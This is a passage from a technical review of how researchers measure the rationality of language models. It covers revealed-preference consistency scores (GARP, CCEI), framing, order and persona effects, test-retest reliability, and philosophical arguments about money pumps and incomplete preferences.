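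The number of cycles grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so a researcher should expect about 11 cycles even from an agent whose preferences contain none.

Repeating the questions distinguishes slips from circular preferences. The agent above will pick C over A in about 2 of 20 repeats, while an agent with circular preferences and the same slip rate will pick it in about 18. Suppose the researcher observes A over B, B over C and C over A, each in 17 of 20 repeats. On at least one of these pairs, an agent without circular preferences would give the observed answer no more than half the time, so its chance of giving that answer 17 or more times would be at most 0.13%. Slips are therefore a poor explanation. A researcher who searches all 120 sets for cycles needs a stricter threshold, because a cycle is more likely to appear by chance in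 a larger search. Song and colleagues' Bayes factors make the same distinction using a fuller statistical model of the choices.

Repeating a prompt only removes errors that vary from run to run. At temperature 0, a model gives practically the same answer to the same prompt every time. If a quirk of the prompt causes an error, 20 repeats will produce the same wrong answer 20 times, which looks like a firm preference. The researcher can expose such an error only by changing the prompt.

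### Order, wording and missing answers

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes separate measures of how often people who rate model answers give the same response when a question is repeated unchanged, when its framing changes, and when the two options swap places. Disagreement on an unchanged question suggests that the rater has no real opinion, whereas disagreement after a swap suggests carelessness or a failure to do the task. Researchers can calculate the same measures for a model, but not all the diagnoses apply, because a model's answers to an unchanged question may vary simply because its temperature is high.

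Researchers usually control for option order by swapping the options and averaging the results. Suppose a model picks portfolio A in 90% of runs when A comes first and in 40% when it comes second. The average is 65%. If the researcher averages the log odds instead, as one would if position added a constant to the token scores, the estimate is 71%. Either figure can hide a large position effect, so the researcher should also report the 50-point gap, since a user sees the options in only one order.

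The options in longer menus need to be shuffled. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 tended to choose the first or last of 11 options because "all or nothing" is a common phrase in its training text. If the options run in order along the budget line, the first and last are also the extreme bundles, which spend all the money on one good. Shuffling the menu would show whether the model favoured extreme bundles or the ends of the list.

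For wording, Andrews recommends writing the formal problem first, generating several descriptions of it, and testing all the answers together, so that any violations caused by paraphrasing count against the model. Separate tests could miss these violations because a model could follow one stable rule under each wording and still contradict itself between wordings. An average over wordings can also hide a complete failure under one of them. When Chen and colleagues reworded the prices, GPT-3.5 almost stopped responding to them. Its correlation between relative price and relative quantity weakened from close to −1 to −0.05 for risk and −0.12 for time.

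Invalid answers and refusals are easy to overlook because researchers often discard them and ask again. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published experiments on language models and found that only four reported the share of invalid answers. The larger that share, the less the valid answers can show. If 10% of answers are missing and the model picks A in 60% of the rest, its share for A could be from 54% to 64%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. In a budget experiment, a model that refuses only at extreme prices could skip the rounds most likely to expose a contradiction. Reporting how many refusals occurred and on which questions would reveal this.

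### Short answers and familiar questions

A prompt that demands a single letter leaves the model no room to calculate, so a poor score may result from the format. But full reasoning may change the preferences being measured instead of revealing them more clearly. The risk preferences of Buchanan and Foster's small models shifted in different directions when the models reasoned first. A researcher can ask the same questions both ways and report a score for each.

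A good score may also come from memory. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes how the economist John Horton checked for this in 2023. Horton translated classic experiments into other languages, replaced the snow shovels in one with artisan bread, and wrote prompts intended to reverse the known results. The models' patterns of choice persisted despite these changes.

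This makes it unlikely that the models were reciting stored answers, but they could still have learned the general lesson of the experiments from textbooks. New numbers are most informative when they change the right answer. In the disease problem, for example, a researcher could let the certain programme save 150 people and the gamble save either 200 or 600. The gamble then saves more people whatever happens, so the researcher could detect a model that still picks the certain programme because people usually do.

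A model cannot recite stored answers in budget experiments with random prices. However, it may have learned a spending rule that works in the standard format, and a test with new prices in that format would not detect this.

### Four models under different prompting tactics

Wang and colleagues designed their budget experiment to measure how much such choices matter. In the baseline, the four models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers. The researchers used each model's default temperature, described a payment rule, and checked that the model understood the task. They ran each condition 100 times per model.

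All four models had much higher CCEIs than simulated agents that chose at random. In earlier human experiments with comparable tasks, average CCEIs ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. The table shows the results of putting all 25 questions into one prompt.

| Model | Risk: one at a time | Risk: all in one prompt | Social: one at a time | Social: all in one prompt |
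|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

Qwen outscored Llama on risk when the questions came one at a time, but the order reversed when they came together, so even the ranking of two models can depend on the format. The effect is also the opposite of what Andrews and Sarkar found for probabilities, where putting the questions in a single prompt removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. This may be because a capable model can compare its answers when it sees all the questions, while a small one struggles to do 25 calculations in one reply.

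Neither format tests whether a model would choose consistently when it cannot see its other choices. To test that, the researcher would have to ask each question in a fresh session.

Other changes mattered less. Temperatures between 0 and 1 had no effect on the CCEI, and removing the payment rule made no substantial difference. A worked example affected only the social task. Oddly, Qwen became less consistent as the hypothetical stakes rose.

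Wang and colleagues also ran a kind of Turing test. They repeatedly drew one CCEI from a model and one from a person, and calculated which was more typical of people. All four models passed, while random agents' scores were less typical than the person's in 87–88% of comparisons. But the models passed mostly by tying, because both they and most people score close to 1.

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues recommend using default temperatures with a fixed random seed, the usual payment rule, and worked examples with comprehension questions. They also recommend asking one question at a time, allowing open answers, reporting invalid ones, and avoiding personas unless the research needs them. These practices are meant to make comparisons with human experiments easier, and they do. But they may overstate how consistent small models are in ordinary use. Qwen, for example, is less consistent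 when a user pastes 25 purchasing decisions into one message than when it gets them one at a time.

### Why studies of personas disagree

Wang and colleagues also assigned each model 14 personas in turn. Eight were demographic, such as "elderly" or "female", and six were occupations, such as journalist or economist, with a list of typical duties. None of the 112 comparisons with the baseline showed a significant change in the CCEI.

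Personas had much more effect on what the models chose in four behavioural games, where 100 of 280 comparisons were significant. Occupations changed behaviour more often than demographic labels did (48% against 26%). In one of the games, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The smallest offer the models would accept was the decision most sensitive to personas, changing in 52% of comparisons.

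This is what one would expect if a persona replaces one utility function with another. But the games and the budget tasks are different tests, so the results don't show that a model given new preferences would follow them consistently. Chen and colleagues measured both consistency and fitted preferences in the same budget tasks. Demographic personas changed neither in GPT-3.5, although both vary with demographics in people. GPT-3.5 may have ignored the persona and responded only to the exchange rates, in which case its unchanged consistency score is weak evidence of robustness.

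Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, reports that specialist roles reduce consistency. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini standing instructions for a basic agent, a biotechnology expert and an economist. Each agent did the usual 25-round budget task 100 times. For comparison, Wen included GPT-3.5 figures attributed to Chen and colleagues.

| Agent | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
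| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, new version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
| GPT-3.5, as given by Wen | 3 | 0.873 |

The violation counts are poor evidence against specialisation, because the original basic agent had 99 violations and the biotechnology expert had 88. Wen's case depends on the CCEI figures, which are hard to believe. If the counts are totals for 100 runs, as the table suggests, at least 12 of the biotechnology expert's runs had no violation and therefore a CCEI of 1. Those runs would bring the average to 0.12, so the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01. With a fixed budget, that would require the price of some good to vary about a hundredfold between rounds. The GPT-3.5 row has a similar problem. With only 3 violations, the average should be at least 0.97, and Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997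 in every domain. An error in recording or scoring the answers seems more likely than choices this extreme.

The designs also differ in ways that could produce a real disagreement. Wang and colleagues' economist persona had no effect on any of their four models, so the label alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Wen's instructions also gave the agents priorities. The biotechnology expert was told to emphasise safety standards and ethical compliance, which have no obvious bearing on a choice between product A and product B, so a model might interpret them differently from one round to the next. Wen also describes starting rounds in fresh conversations, whereas Wang and colleagues' models could see their earlier choices and repeat the same rule. Wang and colleagues rejected answers whose points didn't add up to 100, so such mistakes could not lower the score.

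Testing Wen's instructions with Wang and colleagues' procedure, on the same models, would show which of these differences matters. For now, there is stronger evidence that ordinary personas don't change the CCEI, but it comes from a simple task and from models that newer ones have replaced.

Personas can affect correctness too. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* describes experiments in which expert personas did not generally improve accuracy, while telling models to answer like a toddler made four of the six less accurate, so a role can apparently suppress an ability more easily than add one.

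### Repeating the whole test

If a score measures a lasting trait, it should be similar when the researcher repeats the test. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a paper on measures of attitudes to uncertainty, researchers usually test people twice, 7 to 14 days apart, and may regard a correlation of 0.8 as evidence of reliability.

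Measures of economic rationality fall well short of this in people. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, combined three experiments of their own with five published datasets, covering more than 1,600 people. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

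reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of error)

In one experiment, 148 people divided money between themselves and a friend in 40 rounds, then did it again. The reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on whether they used a diagram, a slider or a list of bundles. Agreement between scores from different displays was about 0.4, so a person who looked consistent with the slider did not necessarily look consistent with the list. Reliability over five months was 0.51 among those who returned.

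Nitsch and colleagues think the reliability is low because people differ too little. Suppose the error in a score has a standard deviation of 0.02. If people's true scores have the same standard deviation, the reliability is 0.5. In a more varied group, with a standard deviation of 0.06, the same test has a reliability of 0.9. A test can therefore measure each person fairly accurately and still be useless for ranking them. In their data, the group average predicted a person's next score about twice as accurately as that person's own previous score did. Careless mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of the low reliability, since letting people revise some of their choices improved neither the reliability nor their consistency.

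The CCEI may also be unreliable across sets of choices. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the correlation between people's CCEIs on two sets of choices was −0.03, and a lack of variation between people did not explain it. The correlation was 0.30 for the Houtman-Maks index, which is the size of the largest subset of choices that satisfies GARP. A single bad choice can change the CCEI greatly, but it counts as only one error among 25 in the Houtman-Maks index.

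If GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both score 1.000 on a test, the test cannot rank them, however many times a researcher repeats it. The test can more easily distinguish them from a model that scores 0.74.

A model can also repeat its choices more consistently than people do. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate 200 people based on interviews with them. In five economic games, two runs of the simulation with identical settings produced the same choice 89% of the time, while the people, tested two weeks apart, repeated their choices 53% of the time. This is evidence that the model's choices are stable in one configuration, but little evidence of how it would choose under a different prompt.

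*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out that a measurement may give different results on two occasions because the thing it measures has changed. If a company updates a model and the model's CCEI falls, the new version may be less consistent, or the test may be unreliable. A researcher can tell which by keeping access to the old version and running both versions several times on the same questions.

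Few published retests of this kind exist for the CCEI, and comparing separate studies can be misleading. On the social task, GPT-4o looks no more consistent than GPT-3.5 when answers are open-ended. It looks much more consistent when answers come from a menu, but the two studies used menus of different lengths.

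## Where the definitions agree and where they conflict

A model that rates "a storm that causes a flood" as more likely than "a storm" shows a textbook bias. Its probabilities are also incoherent, and a user who bet on them would lose money, so the model fails under several definitions of rationality. Other agents pass under one definition and fail under another. In some cases, whether an agent counts as rational depends on a norm that philosophers and economists dispute.

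### Five agents

Suppose five agents each manage $1,000 for the same user. She wants the highest expected value after a year and leaves smaller matters to their judgment.

- The loss-averse agent counts losses double and takes its reference point from the wording. It can hold cash or buy a fund that will be worth $900 or $1,150 with equal probability. If the prompt gives these final amounts, the agent compares an average of $1,025 with $1,000 and buys. If the prompt describes the same fund as an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $150, the loss counts as $200 and the agent refuses.
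- The dogmatic agent is certain that one technology fund will double in value, and puts everything into it. The fund is in fact a poor investment.
- The cyclic agent compares funds with equal expected returns on three criteria and picks whichever wins on two of them. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C for safety, B, C, A for ease of withdrawal, and C, A, B for ethics. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement.
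- The undecided agent cannot rank an ethical fund against one that allows easy withdrawals. It keeps whichever it already holds, even if the other comes with an extra dollar.
- The disloyal agent always buys the fund that pays its developer the highest commission.

The mathematician Kenneth May described a rule like the cyclic agent's in 1954, as the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

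| Agent | Choices fit some utility function | Probabilities cohere, and choices follow from them | Does well by the user's goal | Few cognitive biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse | Only if the two wordings count as different choices | Probabilities pass; choices pass on the same condition | Fails: gives up $25 on average under one wording | Fails |
| Dogmatic | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes tests of wording, fails tests of overconfidence |
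| Cyclic | Fails | Probabilities pass, choices fail | Passes unless a trader exploits the cycle | Passes |
| Undecided | Fails | Probabilities pass, but leave some choices open | Passes | Passes most tests, but seems to have a status quo bias |
| Disloyal | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The dogmatic agent is consistent, because no Dutch book exists against it, but it is also biased, because it is badly overconfident. New evidence won't correct this overconfidence, since Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged.

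The cyclic agent is unbiased but inconsistent. It gives the same answers whatever the wording, option order or anchor, yet no utility function fits them. Textbook questions would not reveal this inconsistency, because they are designed to detect errors that are common in people and none of them involves these three funds.

The undecided agent is harder to judge. In a test of status quo bias, it would be given the ethical fund in one session and the flexible fund in another, and it would keep whichever it was given. A biased person would do the same, but their bias would be distorting an underlying ranking, which the agent doesn't have. The agent fails under the first definition because it refuses to swap even for an extra dollar, which shows that it isn't simply indifferent between the funds.

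### When two descriptions are the same choice

If both prompts offer the loss-averse agent the same choice, it prefers the fund to cash and also cash to the fund, and no utility function can represent both preferences. But if "ending up with $900" and "losing $100" are different outcomes, one utility function fits all its choices. Framing invariance therefore connects the two definitions, because a framing effect is an inconsistency only if both descriptions count as the same choice. The experimenter has to decide whether they do, since this can't be determined from the agent's choices.

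This judgment needs limits, because if every change of description could make a new outcome, no pattern of choices would ever be inconsistent. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He applies this to a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. However, staying at home when the only alternative is mountaineering makes him a coward, and if he can reasonably care about that, "staying at home" is two different outcomes and the cycle disappears.

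Applying the rule requires a view on what an agent may reasonably care about. A user may care about losing money she already has. Her agent should then measure losses from what she owns, whatever the prompt emphasises. It is much harder to see why she would want the reference point to change with the wording. Experimenters can also accidentally give two descriptions different meanings. In the disease problem, some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. Writing "exactly 200 will be saved and 400 will die" removes that ambiguity.

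Another reason to treat the two descriptions of the fund as one choice is that a trader who controls the wording can profit from the loss-averse agent. He first describes the fund in final amounts and charges a $10 fee. The fund averages $1,015 after the fee, so the agent swaps its $1,000 in cash for it. He then describes the fund as an even chance of losing $110 or gaining $140, and offers $985 for it. The agent now counts losses double, so it values keeping the fund at (140 − 220)/2, or −40, and a sure loss of $15 at −30. It sells and ends up with $985 instead of $1,000, which is worse under either description.

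### The money pump argument

The trader's scheme is a money pump, a kind of scheme philosophers use to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. In the simplest version, the cyclic agent holds fund A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, and finally B for A at a price of $1. The agent prefers what it is offered each time, so it ends up holding A again with a dollar less.

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by working backwards from the last one. It would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A minus a dollar. It prefers C to that, so it stops after the first swap and pays nothing.

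Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers. The agent again holds A:

1. It can pay $1 to keep A and end the offers.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B, which ends the offers.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C or keep A.

At the last offer, the agent would take C. So at the second, it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first, it is choosing between B and A minus a dollar, and it prefers A even at that price. Its foresight leads it to pay a dollar for something it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

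To conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational, *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on six premises:

- An agent that prefers one option to another still prefers it at some small extra cost.
- A rational agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where it can reach those choices without having made an irrational one.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on the options that remain open.
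- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If preferences force an agent to act irrationally in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

Given the last premise, it doesn't matter whether such traders exist. Song and colleagues mention a more practical worry, that agents with cyclic preferences may systematically lose out in markets. How much they lose would depend on how often real offers form a cycle.

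Transitivity also covers indifference, so arguing for it takes a further step. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her strict preferences don't form a cycle. They do if one lump is free, two cost one cent and three cost two cents. She then prefers two lumps to three because they taste the same and cost less, three to one because of the taste, and one to two because they taste the same and one is free. This step assumes that any small cost breaks a tie, which is itself a special case of transitivity. Gustafsson therefore gives a second argument that avoids the assumption, but both arguments require complete preferences.

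### Sticking to a plan

Another objection is that the agent could plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers six versions of it and rejects them all.

If the agent follows its plan while preferring to deviate, it acts against its preferences, which should already include everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to match the plan, it avoids the problem by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to discredit. If adopting the plan makes deviation impossible, the agent has an option that the original problem did not include. The agent might also care about keeping to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because once A is no longer available, the missed chance to keep it is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may rationally care about,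 which purely formal decision theory does not do.

His replies are less relevant to a user who only wants to avoid losing money. A developer could instruct an agent to refuse any trade that would leave it with its original holding and less cash. The agent's preferences might still be irrational, but nobody could exploit them in this way.

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, draws a more modest conclusion from the same arguments. Money pumps and Dutch books work only against agents that decide about each offer separately. An agent that considered all the offers together would never choose a combination that guaranteed a loss. The arguments therefore support the advice that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it is going to make its decisions one at a time. Rabinowicz finds this advice most compelling when the offers come at different times, because deciding about them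 jointly is then difficult.

On this view, the axioms matter a good deal for language models. A user may ask one question today and a related one tomorrow in a new conversation with no record of the first, so the model cannot decide about them together.

### Whether avoiding losses requires a utility function

Goldstein notes in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that some AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to become expected utility maximisers because this would protect them from money pumps. These researchers often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies, which leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.

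The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that violating the axioms of expected utility theory exposes an agent to avoidable losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and a similar one by the statistician Leonard Savage, have no bearing on whether an agent that violates their axioms will lose anything. Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities. The complete class theorem links undominated strategies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments try to establish the axioms, but they rest on substantive premises that may be false.

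Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose the undecided agent holds the ethical fund. Since it doesn't prefer either fund, it could swap the ethical fund for the flexible one, and later swap back for the ethical fund minus a dollar. It would then have paid a dollar for something it could have kept. But its preferences never compel it to make either swap, and it can avoid the loss by following a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it previously turned down.

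The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance. Suppose the policy rules out option Y because Y is worse than an option X that the agent gave up. Suppose also that the only other option left is Z, and the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is worse than X too. Giving up X would then have led only to worse options, so an agent that knew the offers in advance would have kept X and never faced this choice.

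One reply to Thornley is that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since every theorem has assumptions and it is easy to prove that an agent willing to pay for every step around a cycle will lose money. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it shows only that preferences must not be cyclic. Both sides agree that completeness needs a separate argument, so they disagree mostly about words.

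In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell give a more substantial reply. Wentworth had once defended an agent that keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. The two now argue that such an agent follows a dominated strategy, because it could do better by its own standards if it committed itself to more complete preferences. Defenders of incomplete preferences respond that if the agent knows a better option is available, it won't choose a worse one, and if it doesn't know, it has no reason to change its preferences.

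*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with proofs. An agent following the paper's rule considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier. The paper proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. It also addresses the worry that, after enough choices, the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete. In its example, a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards one of them arbitrarily. An observer can then predict where the mule will end up, but this doesn't show that the mule prefers that option.

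Gustafsson had already objected to policies of this kind, arguing that an agent with no preference between its remaining options has no reason to let a lost opportunity decide between them. The dispute depends largely on his premise that only the options still open matter. Even if that premise is correct, a developer can still build an agent that consults a record of past offers. An agent's resistance to exploitation is therefore not evidence that it has a utility function.

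### Ambiguity, the Allais pattern and incomplete preferences

Three patterns of choice violate expected utility theory but have respectable defenders.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Offered a $100 prize for a correct bet on one draw, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite.

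The maxmin expected utility model, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised in 1989, permits both preferences. The agent considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each bet by the worst of them. If black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case averages are:

| Bet | Worst-case average |
|---|---|
| Red | $33 |
| Black | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 |

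Andrews observes that some people might want a system facing genuine uncertainty to be ambiguity averse.

The Allais pattern, named after the economist Maurice Allais, involves known odds. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. This violates independence, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options.

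The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility permits this pattern. It limits independence to gambles that rank the possible states of the world in the same order. The agent multiplies each step up in utility by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*², and the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. In the first pair, the certain million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901. In the second pair, the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.11², or 0.0121, and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 2 × 0.10², or 0.02. Like many people, the agent chooses the certain million in the first pair and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

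| Pattern | What it violates | A weaker system that permits it | What that system still rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | Independence, or a single set of probabilities | Maxmin expected utility; the broader class of variational preferences | Cycles and gaps in preferences |
| Allais pattern | Independence | Risk-weighted expected utility | Cycles and gaps in preferences |
| Incomplete preferences | Completeness | A set of expected utility functions instead of one | Cycles of strict preference |

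*The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) removes completeness from a standard set of axioms. A set of expected utilities then represents the agent's preferences, and the agent prefers one option to another only when the first has higher expected utility under every member of the set.

Gustafsson argues that all three patterns are irrational. In his argument against violating independence, an agent pays to avoid its own later choice. Suppose an agent prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. It holds a ticket with a 25% chance of leading to a second draw, which has an 80% chance of paying $4,000, so its overall chance of winning $4,000 is 20%. If it reaches the second draw, a trader will offer to replace the draw with $3,000 for certain. The agent knows it would accept, so its ticket is effectively a 25% chance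 of $3,000, and it would pay a small fee in advance for a ticket without the later offer. But it could have kept the original ticket for free and refused the swap.

Sticking to a plan would again avoid the fee, so anyone who accepts resolute choice can reject this argument too. Researchers who count ambiguity aversion or the Allais pattern as an error are therefore relying on a disputed norm and should name it. They can also test the weaker standards directly. Andrews points to methods that Polisson and colleagues developed in 2020 to check a finite set of choices, and to a 2026 study by Dembo and colleagues that applied such tests to people's portfolio choices.

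### Whether next-word prediction rules out rationality

Relaxing independence or completeness would not rescue a model whose preferences are cyclic, and Goldstein argues that language models cannot avoid such preferences. An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest average value, whereas a language model picks an answer because of how probable it is as a continuation of the prompt. Suppose a model is uncertain which ranking of three actions should guide its answer:

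| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The probabilities that A ranks above B, that B ranks above C, and that C ranks above A are each 0.6. A model that always gives its most probable answer will therefore choose in a cycle.

Goldstein makes a similar argument about forecasts. Suppose events A and B cannot both happen, and the model considers three hypotheses about their chances:

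| Probability of the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most probable answers are 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". If it buys $100 bets on A and B and sells one on "A or B" at those prices, it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

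Both arguments assume that the model's token probabilities respect the meaning of the questions and that the model remains uncertain. Goldstein considers three responses:

- A model that sees its earlier answers in one long conversation can make later ones agree with them. He accepts this, but concludes that any rational agent would then belong to the conversation instead of the underlying model.
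- A model might have coherent beliefs in its internal representations. He replies that these do not guide its output as beliefs guide action, through an estimate of which act best satisfies its desires.
- The token probabilities might ignore logical relations between questions, or be close to 0 or 1. He replies that either would make the model worse at predicting text, so training pushes against it.

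The arguments show how incoherence can arise, but not that it must. Suppose a model's scores for A, B and C are always 2, 1 and 0, whichever pair is presented. Under the random utility model, all six rankings have some probability, but the higher-scoring option in each pair is always the more probable answer, so the most probable answers never form a cycle. Goldstein mentions models of this kind but leaves them for further research. Cycles also seem rare in practice, at least in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

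Goldstein's account of forecasts doesn't match the best available measurements either. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B's answers hardly varied between repetitions, and averaging them reduced its incoherence only modestly. If uncertainty between answers were the main problem, averaging would have largely fixed it, as it does in the example. Most of the incoherence must have come from how the model answered related questions, a source Goldstein excludes by assuming that token probabilities respect meaning.

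### Whether rational choice theory is the wrong frame

Some critics think language models should not be judged by these standards. Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that disputes whether rational choice theory is an appropriate foundation for language models' behaviour. *We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* argues that language models only imitate the pursuit of goals. On this view, a model that learns chess from text is not trying to win, because it receives the same reward whether the moves it predicts win or lose.

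That objection describes training on text alone. Developers also train current models with rewards for correct answers and completed tasks, so success does affect what these models learn. The objection is still a good reason to doubt that a fitted utility function describes a model's goals. Goldstein makes a related point about explaining violations of the axioms. Psychologists can often describe people who violate them as pursuing their goals while noise or a particular bias interferes. For a language model, he thinks the token probabilities explain the output better than any combination of goals and biases.

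These standards can still be used to evaluate decisions despite both objections. Even if a model has no desires, a utility function can summarise its choices and predict new ones, and a user still loses money if the model trades her savings around a cycle.

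## Measuring consistency and bias in the same model

Most experiments measure either consistency or bias. Chen and colleagues calculated the CCEI of GPT-3.5, while Bini and colleagues tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries for biases. Comparing such results cannot show whether consistency and bias are related, because the models, prompts and settings all differ. Buchanan and Foster came closer by running all their tests on the same twelve models. The models ranked portfolios almost without cycles, but an option's position in the menu affected their choices.

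A joint measurement has to use one version of a model, with the same temperature, reasoning mode and system prompt throughout. Companies sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the researcher needs to record which version produced the responses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, requested three OpenAI models by general names such as "gpt-4.1" and logged the dated version used. They reached three others through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, and their logs don't include which company ran the model.

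Each score also needs its own estimate of error. If a model is close to evenly split between two options, measuring the effect of wording to within 10 percentage points takes about 190 answers per wording. A full set of 25 budgets gives only one CCEI, so estimating its error requires repeating the whole set.

Running a consistency test and a bias test separately on the same model shows whether it can pass one and fail the other. To find out how a bias affects consistency, the researcher has to run the consistency test both with and without the detail suspected of causing the bias.

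### The same budgets in two wordings

Suppose a company is about to lose a $30,000 fund, and the model has 12 points to spend on rescuing part of it. The model can buy certain rescue, which saves money however a coin lands, and coin-flip rescue, which saves money only if the coin lands heads. The gain wording describes how much of the fund each purchase would save, and the loss wording describes how much would still be lost. If the model buys $5,000 of certain rescue and $2,000 of coin-flip rescue, the gain wording describes this as saving $7,000 on heads and $5,000 on tails. The loss wording describes it as losing $23,000 on heads and $25,000 on tails.

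The table gives invented purchases for two rounds. Prices are in points per $1,000 rescued, and purchases are in thousands of dollars.

| Round | Price of certain rescue | Price of coin-flip rescue | Bought under gain wording (certain, coin-flip) | Bought under loss wording (certain, coin-flip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | (5, 2) | (2, 8) |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | (3.5, 3) | (1, 18) |

The purchases under the gain wording satisfy GARP. In round 1 the model could have afforded the bundle it bought in round 2, but in round 2 the round 1 bundle would have cost 16 points. The purchases under the loss wording also satisfy GARP, because the round 2 bundle would have cost 20 points in round 1. The CCEI is therefore 1 under each wording.

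The pooled purchases are inconsistent. In round 1, under the loss wording, the model bought (2, 8) when (3.5, 3) would have cost only 10 of its 12 points. In round 2, under the gain wording, it bought (3.5, 3) when (2, 8) would have cost only 10. The inconsistency disappears when the budgets shrink below 10/12 of their size, so the pooled CCEI is 0.83. The model has two stable preferences, a cautious one when the prompt mentions savings and a bolder one when it mentions losses. It would have scored perfectly on a GARP test in either wording alone.

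| CCEI within each wording | Pooled CCEI | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High in both | High | One utility function comes close to fitting all the choices |
| High in both | Low | The model has two stable but different preferences |
| High in one, low in the other | Low | One of the wordings disrupts the model's choices |
| Low in both | Low | The model has no stable preference in either wording |

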